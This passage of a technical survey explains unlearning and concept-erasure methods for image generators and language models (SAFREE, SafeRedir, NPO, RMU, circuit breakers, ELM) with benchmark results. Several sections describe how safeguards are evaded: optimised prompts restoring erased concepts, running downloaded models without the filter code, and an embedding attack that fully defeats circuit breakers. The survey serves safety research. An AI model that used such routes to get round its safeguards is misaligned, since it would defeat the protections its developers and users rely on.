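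To test a token, the program averages the embeddings of the other tokens in the prompt and measures the distance from that average to the unsafe subspace. If the prompt is clearly farther from the subspace without the token, the token was pulling the prompt towards it. The program flags a token when the distance measured without it is more than 1% above the average distance for the other tokens. In a prompt of three tokens with distances of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.95, the program flags only the third.

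Deleting the flagged word could garble the prompt. SAFREE instead removes only the part of its embedding that lies in the unsafe subspace:

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

Here $P_C$ projects a vector onto the unsafe subspace, and $I - P_C$ subtracts that projection from the vector. If the unsafe subspace is the horizontal axis, the embedding (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). The matrix $P_I$ then projects the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's embeddings, to keep it close to what the user wrote.

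SAFREE also adjusts how many denoising steps use the filtered prompt. With $\cos$ for the similarity between the original and projected embeddings, the number is

$$t' = 10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1 - \cos)$$

Yoon and colleagues present this as a way to filter strongly only when necessary, but the formula's range is narrow, from 5 steps for identical embeddings to 7 for entirely unrelated ones. Harmless prompts are protected mainly by the token test, which leaves unflagged words unchanged. A last component weakens the image features that respond to the flagged words.

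Across five test sets, SAFREE reduced unsafe content by 22% compared with other methods that need no training. It also runs on larger image generators and on video generators. The list of terms is easy to change, so SAFREE can also be adapted to individual users. Yoon and colleagues mention people with post-traumatic stress disorder, who may find pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing.

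Later methods find the unsafe directions from examples instead of a list of words. *DTVI* (2026) trains a linear classifier on the embeddings of unsafe prompts, removes the directions it finds, and then moves the prompt by the average difference between paired safe and unsafe prompts. A further intervention during denoising weakens any remaining unsafe influence. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies the idea to the activations of a newer type of denoiser, much as other researchers redirect activations in language models. It builds its pairs by rewriting only the harmful part of a prompt and keeping the subject, scene, lighting and style. It discards any pair in which the rewriting changes the main subject, which avoids the mismatches that were a problem for Safe-CLIP.

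All of these methods assume that unsafe prompts share some region or direction. *Keep It CALM* (2026) examines how well one region can cover every kind of unsafe content. In three different text encoders, a projection built from all unsafe categories together changed unsafe prompts most and harmless prompts less, including those on nearby subjects. The assumption holds in part, but removing a broader region to cover more unsafe content also affects more harmless prompts. The paper's method first sorts prompts so that it does not treat them all the same way.

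### Detecting an unsafe image before it is finished

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, combine detection with redirection. SafeRedir is a small separate program that watches the generation and changes the prompt's embedding only when the picture seems to be turning unsafe. At each denoising step it works as follows:

1. A classifier receives the half-finished latent representation, the prompt's embedding and the step number, and decides whether the current state is safe.
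2. If the state is unsafe, a second network predicts a direction for each token, which should take its embedding across the boundary into the safe region.
3. Two further outputs set how far each token should move and which tokens should stay as they are.
4. The denoiser continues with the new embedding for several steps, so that the process does not switch back and forth.

For a token that the mask selects, the new embedding is

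$$\hat p = p + \alpha\,\lVert p\rVert\,\tilde\Delta$$

where $\tilde\Delta$ is the direction, with length one, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If a token's embedding is (3, 4), its length is 5. With the direction (−1, 0) and $\alpha = 0.6$, it moves by 3 to (0, 4). The mask can in principle take values between 0 and 1, but the published equations rescale the direction to length one after applying it. This cancels any partial value, so in effect the mask either stops a token from moving or does nothing, and $\alpha$ alone controls the distance.

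The networks learn from pairs of prompts that differ only in the unsafe concept, such as a naked and a clothed woman by the same waterfall. Adding the difference between the embeddings of two such prompts removed the concept from only 14.27% of images. A learned direction raised this to 60.40%. Tripling the size of the shift raised it to 99.87%, but the FID almost doubled, from 109 to 201. Because of these results, the method predicts a separate distance for each token.

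The classifier works best when it uses the text, the latent representation and the step number together. On a set of prompts written to evade safeguards, it recognised 51.7% of the denoising steps as unsafe when given only the text, and 42.4% when given only the latent, since early latents are mostly noise. With all three inputs, it recognised 74.7% of the steps, and at least one step in 99.6% of cases. One detection is enough to trigger redirection, so every harmless image also has many chances to set off a false alarm. Liu and colleagues list suppressing benign requests among the method's main risks.

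In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeRedir kept nudity out of 99.84% of images, Van Gogh's style out of 97.00% and churches out of 96.80%. MACE scored 99.35% on nudity, but only 71.60% on Van Gogh and 83.20% on churches. Safe-CLIP scored 65.47% on nudity. SafeRedir also left the rest of the scene largely intact, whereas many erasure methods remove the person along with the nudity. When a prompt asked for a nude person, a detector found a person in 95.6% of SafeRedir's images, compared with 96.6% for the original model.

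The program takes up 50 megabytes and slows generation by less than 1.5%. Without further training, it removed the target in at least 94% of images on each of six other models from the Stable Diffusion family.

SafeRedir resists optimised prompts unevenly. In tests, a program that searched for prompts to bring back the unlearned concept succeeded for 9.4% of the nudity prompts, 3.1% of the church prompts and 50.2% of the Van Gogh prompts. A style affects the whole picture, so there may be no small group of tokens to correct. A second attack, which also tried to evade the detector, succeeded in at most 7.8% of cases, fewer than the ordinary attack. An attack designed with the defence in mind should do at least as well as one that is not, so this result is better evidence that the new attack is weak than that SafeRedir is strong.

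### Who can switch the safeguard off

Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can send prompts to a model but cannot access the machine that runs it. This assumption fits a commercial website, where the company keeps both the model and the safeguard on its own servers.

This assumption fails once someone can download the model. SLD, SAFREE and SafeRedir leave the generator's weights unchanged and run as extra code beside it. Like the methods based on sparse autoencoders, they only suppress a concept. Anyone who controls the computer can run the model without that code, which requires no training or skill in writing prompts.

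Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP change only the encoders' weights. The denoiser in a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion remains intact and still works with the original CLIP encoder, which is public. Moon and colleagues' method is harder to undo because it builds the redirection into the generator itself, leaving no separate component to remove.

People switch safeguards off in practice. Stable Diffusion came with a checker that withholds inappropriate images after generation. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues went to Lexica, a public website that had just added image generation, and tried prompts they knew would trigger the checker. The site produced the images, apparently without any restriction.

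## Training a language model against the text it should forget

A developer can put safeguards around a language model too, for example by detecting sensitive questions and obscuring the answers. Most unlearning research changes the model's weights instead, so there is no separate safeguard to switch off. The oldest method reverses the usual training objective, making the model less likely to predict the text it should forget.

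### Raising the loss

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied gradient ascent to passages that a model had memorised. For a passage of $T$ tokens, raising the loss is the same as minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

As with images, the loss has no lower bound. A token with a probability of one in a million contributes −13.8 to this sum, and a token with a probability of one in a billion contributes −20.7.

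Under gradient ascent, the updates don't shrink as the model forgets. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When a token has probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that token's own score is $1 - p$. In ordinary training this gradient shrinks as the model learns, and at $p = 0.99$ it is only 0.01. Gradient ascent on the loss lowers $p$, so the gradient grows towards 1 and stays there. The largest updates therefore come from tokens that the model has already stopped predicting, and they change weights that the model also needs for grammar and other abilities.

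Jang and colleagues therefore stop training once the model reproduces a passage no better than text it has never seen, at which point they count the passage as forgotten. They measure this in two ways. First, they give the model the opening of the passage, at every possible length, and check how many ten-token sequences in its continuation also occur in the real one. Second, they calculate the share of tokens that the model guesses correctly. They tested the rule on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, with 32 passages to forget at a time. For the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the first measure fell from 70.4% to 1.6% and the second from 93.4% to 31.0%, while average accuracy on nine standard tasks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, lost 3.5 points of accuracy and most of its ability to hold a conversation.

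Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but forgetting them in four batches of 32 did almost no damage. The damage also depended on the kind of text. After the same amount of training on eight passages, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points when the passages were company emails and by 4.5 points when they were patent descriptions.

One of the passages was a publisher's list of addresses. Before unlearning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model completed the list perfectly when given the first half. Afterwards, it reproduced about 3% of the rest and drifted into "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great." Unlearning stopped the model from reproducing the list but also removed its ability to write a sensible address list.

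In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the endpoint of this process catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. When the model had to forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply. With 10 or 20 authors, it never reached the 0.05 threshold. Stopping early helps, but the right moment varies from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in it.

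### Training on the retain set as well

Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = L_{\text{GA}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

The second term in gradient difference rewards the model for continuing to answer other questions correctly. This helps, but only the first term can fall without limit, so it can outweigh the second. Cutting the probability of one forgotten token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million lowers the total by 9.2, enough to offset a large loss on a retained token, even though the first probability was already negligible. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gradient difference collapsed much as plain gradient ascent did.

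### A brake on each example

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) gives the forgetting loss a floor. Zhang and colleagues derive it from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Let $r_w$ be the preferred answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, and $r_l$ the same ratio for the rejected answer. DPO minimises

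$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l)\big]$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive setting. Unlearning supplies a rejected answer, the one to forget, but no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues drop the term with $r_w$ and double the rest. With $r$ for the remaining ratio, this gives

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

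As $r$ approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. Differentiating shows what happens on the way:

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla \log p(a \mid q)\right]$$

The second factor is the gradient of gradient ascent. The first is a weight that depends on how much the model has already forgotten of the answer $a$ to the question $q$. With $\beta = 1$:

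| Present probability ÷ original probability | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

At the start of training, NPO takes the same steps as gradient ascent. As an answer becomes less likely, NPO gives its gradient less weight, so training concentrates on answers whose probability has fallen less. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely gets about a fiftieth of its initial weight. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

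Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while negative preference optimization (NPO) moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The weights still drift under NPO, but much more slowly.

On TOFU, NPO combined with the retain loss was the only method that passed the 0.05 threshold for forgetting 20 authors and kept most of the model's utility. Increasing the retain loss's weight, up to a factor of 2, also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact, which leaves well-formed wrong answers like those of the retrained reference model. With a retain weight of 12, the method passed the threshold even when the forget set was 90% of the data. These results are somewhat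 optimistic because the main comparison uses each method at the epoch where it forgot best. For the larger forget sets, the test also covered only the standard 20 authors.

### Measuring against the answer itself

NPO's ratio $r$ uses the probability of the whole answer, so how much NPO slows unlearning depends on the answer's length. Suppose every token in an answer has become half as likely. For 20 tokens, $r$ is $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is 0.4. For 40 tokens with the same drop per token, the weight is 0.12, so NPO slows unlearning much more on the longer answer.

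The comparison with the original model causes a second problem. Every answer starts at $r = 1$ and so at full weight, whether the model knew it by heart or barely at all. SimNPO, which Chongyu Fan and co-authors proposed in 2024, removes the original model from the loss and corrects for length. Let $\bar p$ be the answer's average probability per token (the geometric mean). Without an optional margin term, the loss and the weight on the gradient are

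$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+\bar p^{\,\beta})\big], \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{|a|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

For example, a model may have memorised one answer ($\bar p = 0.9$) and hardly know another of the same length ($\bar p = 0.3$). With $\beta = 2$, and leaving out the division by length, their weights are 0.90 and 0.17 from the first step. NPO would start both at 1 and so damage the model to remove the answer it hardly knew.

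### Supplying something else to say

All of these losses train the model to avoid certain text, as ESD does for images. Other methods resemble Concept Ablation and train the model to produce a substitute.

"Who's Harry Potter", by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich (2023), trains a model to continue passages from the novels as if it had never read them. To find out what such a model would write, they train a copy further on the books and look for tokens whose scores rise. Those tokens are the ones specific to Harry Potter. With $v$ for the scores of the possible next tokens, the new target is

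$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{further trained}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose that after "Harry's best friend is" the score of "Ron" rises from 6 to 8 and that of "a" stays at 5. With $\alpha = 5$, the score of "Ron" becomes 6 − 5 × 2 = −4, so "a" is now the more likely continuation. The researchers also replace names from the books with generic ones and record what the original model predicts for the altered text. They then train the model on the resulting targets in the ordinary way. This training has no loss that can diverge, but Zhang and colleagues note that such replacements require hand-crafting.

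Training the model to say "I don't know" takes less preparation. The developer pairs every question in the forget set with a refusal like this and trains on the pairs, either in the ordinary way or with DPO, using the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. Both versions are more stable than gradient ascent, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models also began to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions outside the forget set.

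AltPO, by Anmol Mekala, Vineeth Dorna and co-authors, keeps DPO but replaces the refusal with a plausible alternative answer that a language model writes. If the true answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, the preferred answer might be that she writes crime novels. Feng and colleagues describe this as adding positive feedback from the same domain, unlike NPO and SimNPO, which use only negative feedback.

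When DPO is used for unlearning, its loss can fall without the model forgetting anything, because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the alternative. If training raises the alternative's probability from 0.02 to 0.7 and leaves the true answer's at 0.2, the loss falls substantially.

### Whether a false answer counts as forgetting

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* that unlearning should not aim for the least likely answer or for a refusal. Their example is a TOFU question about which of Edward Patrick Sullivan's books was most influenced by his father's work as a radiologist. The original model correctly names *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*. The reference model, retrained without the text about Sullivan, gives a made-up title, "The X-Ray of Shadows".

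A fluent false answer counts as forgetting by the standard of the reference model, but "I don't know" does not. Lu and colleagues also object to refusals on practical grounds, because if a model declines to discuss exactly the people who asked for deletion, anyone can find out who they were.

However, this standard depends partly on TOFU's design. The reference model generates a made-up title because it was trained on confident answers to questions about authors. If its training data had included admissions of ignorance about unfamiliar names, a refusal would match its behavior. Made-up answers that are harmless for a fictional novelist may also be harmful for a real person. A model that has learned to give the wrong employer or illness replaces a privacy problem with an accuracy problem. Zhang and colleagues accept that refusals may be tolerable when the developer only wants to keep content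 out of the output, and for hazardous knowledge they seem clearly preferable to made-up instructions. Neither a refusal nor a made-up answer shows whether the true answer is still in the weights.

### Eight methods on one benchmark

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ran eight methods on TOFU with the same software and 27 tuning trials per method. They took the harmonic mean of three scores: forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score is high when the model shows little knowledge of the erased authors. The privacy score is based on membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to try to infer whether a text was in its training data. The utility score covers general performance and whether answers about the erased authors are still readable.

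| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
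| "I don't know", DPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

(RMU disrupts the model's activations, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the true token.)

SimNPO comes closest to the reference model on forgetting and loses no utility. Gradient difference forgets about three times as much as the reference model does. This is too much, because unnaturally improbable answers stand out as clearly as memorised ones, and its privacy score is therefore almost zero. NPO and AltPO have the same problem to a lesser degree. They rank low partly because the methods were tuned for forgetting and utility but not privacy, so nothing discouraged excessive forgetting. The tuning left out privacy because a real developer would have no reference model to compare with. Dorna and Mekala helped to develop AltPO, so the ranking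 does not favour their own method. They warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

MUSE, the other widely used benchmark of this kind, tests whether a model meant to forget news articles or books can still recite them, answer questions about them or reveal that it trained on them. Weijia Shi and co-authors introduced it in 2024 and tried eight methods on it. Most reduced recitation and factual recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage, and many damaged the model's general abilities. The leakage results agree with the privacy column above. OpenUnlearning can also run MUSE, but its ranking of eight methods covers only TOFU, so SimNPO's lead there is little evidence of how well it removes whole books.

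### Rewarding answers that cannot be traced

Lu and colleagues' own method, DareU, replaces the loss on a fixed text with a judgement of what the model writes:

1. Before unlearning, train a small classifier to tell which person's data a text comes from. For TOFU, each author counts as a person.
2. Ask the model about an author it should forget, and let it answer freely.
3. Have the classifier estimate the probability that the answer comes from that author's data.
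4. Use reinforcement learning to make answers with a low estimate more likely, and limit how far the model may change in one step.
5. Penalise any change in its predictions on the retain set.

The question about Sullivan shows why the choice of target matters. The classifier scores the correct title at 0.9998, the reference model's invented answer at 0.006, and a collapsed model's answer, "keen keen keen", at 0.28. DareU therefore favours the invented answer, while gradient ascent favours the collapsed model because it makes the true text least likely.

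Lu and colleagues compared the methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 400 TOFU questions to forget. The table gives ROUGE-L recall, which is the share of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduces in the right order. It also gives the share of answers about forgotten authors that were gibberish. The values in the first two columns should match the reference model's.

| Model | ROUGE, forgotten authors | ROUGE, other authors | Gibberish (%) |
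|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0 |
| Retrained reference | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0.419 | 0.601 | 0 |
| "I don't know", DPO | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 24 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 4 |

DareU has the best balance here, but it took 471 seconds, compared with 137 for NPO and 1,224 for retraining. It also needs training data labeled with the owner's name. A company may have these labels for its own fine-tuning data but rarely for text from the web.

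The comparison puts NPO at a disadvantage because Lu and colleagues describe their version as using only the forget set, whereas Zhang and colleagues got their best results with a retain loss. The choice of measure also matters, since NPO's truth ratio (0.596) was closer to the reference model's (0.669) than DareU's was (0.564). Dorna and colleagues found that a version of the truth ratio is much better than ROUGE at distinguishing models that know the erased authors from models that don't.

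A model trained against a classifier may also learn to fool it, so Lu and colleagues used two other methods to trace answers to their sources. The score from a second classifier fell from 0.82 to 0.42, about as much as the first classifier's. The score from a method based on watermarks hidden in the training text fell only from 0.85 to 0.70, so some of the erased authors' influence apparently remained.

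Longer texts were harder to unlearn. On abstracts of scientific papers, DareU lowered ROUGE for the forgotten abstracts from 0.825 to 0.456, compared with 0.172 for the reference model. Gradient difference lowered it to 0.243 but halved the score on the other abstracts.

In another test, Lu and colleagues added paraphrases of the forgotten TOFU answers to the retain set. The reference model then still had much of that knowledge and scored 0.559. DareU scored 0.453. Training a little more on the retain set, with no forgetting loss, came closer to the reference score, at 0.599.

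## Disrupting a language model's internal representation of a subject

NPO and DareU train a language model on the words it predicts or writes. A developer can also intervene earlier by changing the activations the model computes while it reads a question. If the activations for a virology question carry no usable information, the later layers have nothing to build an answer from.

### Pushing activations towards a random vector

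The best-known method of this kind is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with the WMDP benchmark. The developer freezes one copy of the model, trains another, and picks one layer at which to compare them. The program draws a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it fixed throughout training. On text from the forget set, training pushes the activation of every token towards a multiple of that vector:

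$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h(t)$ is the trained copy's activation for token $t$ at the chosen layer, $T$ is the number of tokens and $c$ sets the length of the target. On text from the retain set, training holds the activations to those of the frozen copy, $h^*(t)$:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h(t) - h^*(t)\rVert^2\right], \qquad L_{\text{RMU}} = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

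Suppose activations have two numbers, $u$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $c$ is 10, so the target is (8, 6). If a token from a hazardous paper has the activation (3, 4), its loss starts at (8 − 3)² + (6 − 4)² = 29, and training moves the activation towards (8, 6). Li and colleagues set the retain term's weight, $\alpha$, to 1,200 for the model Zephyr-7B, so moving a harmless token's activation by only 0.1 adds 0.1² × 1,200 = 12 to the loss.

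"The WMDP Benchmark" applies the method at a fairly early layer (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, layer 15 in the larger Yi-34B) and trains only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. The forget set contained the biology papers on which the WMDP questions were based and passages from GitHub about cyberattacks. It left out the questions themselves because the method has to generalise from a sample of text to a whole subject. Wikipedia text worked better as the retain set than harmless biology papers, because training on those papers tended to bring back some of the unlearned knowledge. The paper does not attempt to unlearn chemistry, because the benefit might not have outweighed the damage.

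The table gives the 2024 results as percentages of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU, like WMDP, has four-choice questions, but it tests general knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, virology only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
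| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

None of the three earlier methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B performed nearly as well as RMU. The best of them left accuracy on the biology questions at 43.8% and lowered MMLU to 51.2%. RMU also lowered accuracy on 122 biology questions that the team had judged too sensitive to publish, by about as much as on the public ones. But it removed knowledge of introductory virology along with hazardous virology. The Wikipedia articles used in training provide very little information about where the boundary between the two lies.

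It was less clear whether the knowledge had left the weights. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance. But Li and colleagues conceded that RMU, which changes three layers, may obscure knowledge more than remove it. Further training on the forget set did restore the model's score on computer security.

RMU is still a common baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses it as the only comparison on larger models. The paper's method, UUE, had lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B.

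### Why a random target produces gibberish

RMU began as a method for making a model resemble a novice. Its first version, CUT, pushed activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a lack of expertise. Li and colleagues then found that random vectors of the same length were just as effective, because the method worked by making the activations much larger, which made them hard for later layers to process. Low WMDP scores after RMU are therefore not evidence that the model has become ignorant of the subject.

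*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation of why the model then produces nonsense. It assumes unlearning has worked perfectly, so every token of a hazardous text has nearly the same activation, $c\,u$. The next token therefore no longer depends on the tokens before it, and the model's scores for possible next tokens become close to random, with little confidence in any of them.

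In the two-number example, a question about viral genes and a question about vaccine doses both produce (8, 6), so the later layers can't distinguish them. A model that only lacked a fact would still identify the question and could reply that it can't answer it, but after RMU the model can't identify the question either. Multiple-choice tests don't show this difference because both models would score about 25%.

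Saying "I don't know" requires particular activations, which a random vector is very unlikely to match. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compared random targets with a direction associated with refusing requests. Using the refusal direction changed how often the unlearned model refused, while using a random one had little effect. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) proposes a repair called ReVa, which averages an RMU model's activations on 20 unanswerable questions, such as questions about future discoveries, and then trains the model's activations on the forgotten subject towards that average.

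### Turning activations away from their old direction

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU to a broader goal, which was to stop a model partway through any harmful answer, whatever the subject. Their main technique, representation rerouting, has no fixed target. It trains the activations on harmful text to be perpendicular to the ones the original model would have computed:

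$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h, h^*)\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h^*\rVert$$

The rerouting loss applies to harmful text, and the retain loss applies to everything the model should still do. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until the two count equally.

Take the activation (3, 4) again. Its cosine with itself is 1, so the rerouting loss starts at 1. It reaches zero at (4, −3), which is perpendicular to (3, 4) and has the same length, and training has no reason to turn the vector any further. RMU's target, (8, 6), would be a poor solution here. It is twice as long as (3, 4) but points almost the same way, with a cosine of 48 ÷ 50 = 0.96. Conversely, (4, −3) would be a poor solution for RMU, whose loss would rise from 29 to 97. (With thousands of numbers instead of two, a random vector would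 hardly ever lie so close to the original direction, so in practice RMU changes direction as well as length.)

The two methods also differ in how they move a second harmful text's activation. If it starts at (5, 0), RMU moves it to (8, 6) as well, so the later layers receive the same activation for both texts. Rerouting might move it to (0, 5), which differs from the first text's (4, −3). Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead.

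RMU's loss failed to converge when Zou and colleagues used it in their own training set-up, and they found that the length of RMU's target needs a lot of tuning. Their own loss ignores length, yet the activations often became much longer once the model had started a harmful answer. Given what Li and colleagues found about CUT, rerouting may also work partly by making activations too large for later layers to handle.

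Tests of rerouting used plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Rerouting reduced the average rate at which the model complied from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B, while ratings of ordinary conversation hardly changed. An earlier defence that trained Mistral-7B against one particular attack left the average at 31.7% and lowered its conversation score from 7.6 to 6.0 out of 10. However, rerouting increased the share of ordinary requests that Llama-3-8B refused from 2.2% to 6.2%.

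Some of the benefit is available without changing the activations. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the activations and stop the reply when it detected harm. On five of the tests, this cut Llama-3-8B's average compliance from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting cut it to 3.1%. The attackers did not know about the classifier, so the result probably overstates how well it works.

The rerouting figures were also too optimistic. Zou and colleagues had measured success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for an attack in which the user changes the embeddings the model receives instead of typing words. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported 100% with a slightly modified version of the attack. So the models could still produce the harmful content, and rerouting had only suppressed it. The attack requires the model's weights, so the result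 applies only to models that people can download or steal.

### A target computed from the model's own predictions

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, carried the idea behind ESD over to text. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), computes its target from what the model already knows. For a passage from the forget set, it works as follows:

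1. The frozen model predicts each next token after an introduction saying that an expert in the subject wrote the passage ($c_-$).
2. It predicts them again after an introduction saying that a novice wrote it ($c_+$), and once more with no introduction.
3. The program raises the probability of tokens that are likelier from the novice and lowers that of tokens likelier from the expert.
4. Training moves the model's predictions towards the result.

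With $x_t$ for the next token and $x_{<t}$ for the text so far, the target is

$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose only two continuations are possible, a precise technical term and a vague word. The model normally gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With the expert introduction it gives 0.8 and 0.2, and with the novice one 0.2 and 0.8. At $\eta = 1$, the technical term gets 0.6 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 0.15 and the vague word 0.4 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.6. Scaled to add up to one, these become 0.09 and 0.91.

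By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the brackets is proportional to the probability that a novice wrote the text, divided by the probability that an expert did. The model therefore implicitly classifies its own output. ELM should also produce readable answers, because words such as "the" are about equally likely from novices and experts, so their ratio is close to 1 and the target mostly preserves the grammar.

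A retain loss keeps the model's predictions on other text the same. Smaller models need a third loss, which trains them on passages generated from the target distribution, to keep their answers coherent. ELM trains adapters in the early layers, where Gandikota and colleagues found the edits most precise.

The table compares ELM with RMU. The last column gives perplexity, a measure of fluency based on how well a separate language model predicts the answers. Lower values mean more predictable text. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

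| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

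On Zephyr-7B, the two methods make the model forget equally well, but ELM leaves its answers more readable. After RMU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still answered nearly half of the biology questions correctly and lost 7 points on MMLU, though RMU may have needed better settings there. ELM also worked on Llama-3-70B, where accuracy on the biology questions fell from 82.4% to 32.1% without the extra fluency loss.

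ELM's choice of target mattered: when the researchers replaced it with random scores, Zephyr-7B still answered 57.9% of the biology questions correctly. Both ELM and RMU produce activations of unusual size in the early layers. With ELM, they return to normal by the middle of the network, but with RMU they stay abnormal to the end. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that this is why RMU's output is incoherent.

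Perplexity is a weak measure of whether an answer makes sense. In one experiment with random targets, the model kept repeating the fragment "crefactor", yet its answers had a lower perplexity (9.5) than those of the full ELM method (11.0), because repetition is easy to predict. ELM's answers can be fluent but empty. When asked how two families of viruses differ, the model began, "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant." This is closer to bluffing than to admitting ignorance. It happens because ELM trains the model to answer as a novice would, which includes guessing.

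### Making toxic text resemble harmless text inside the model

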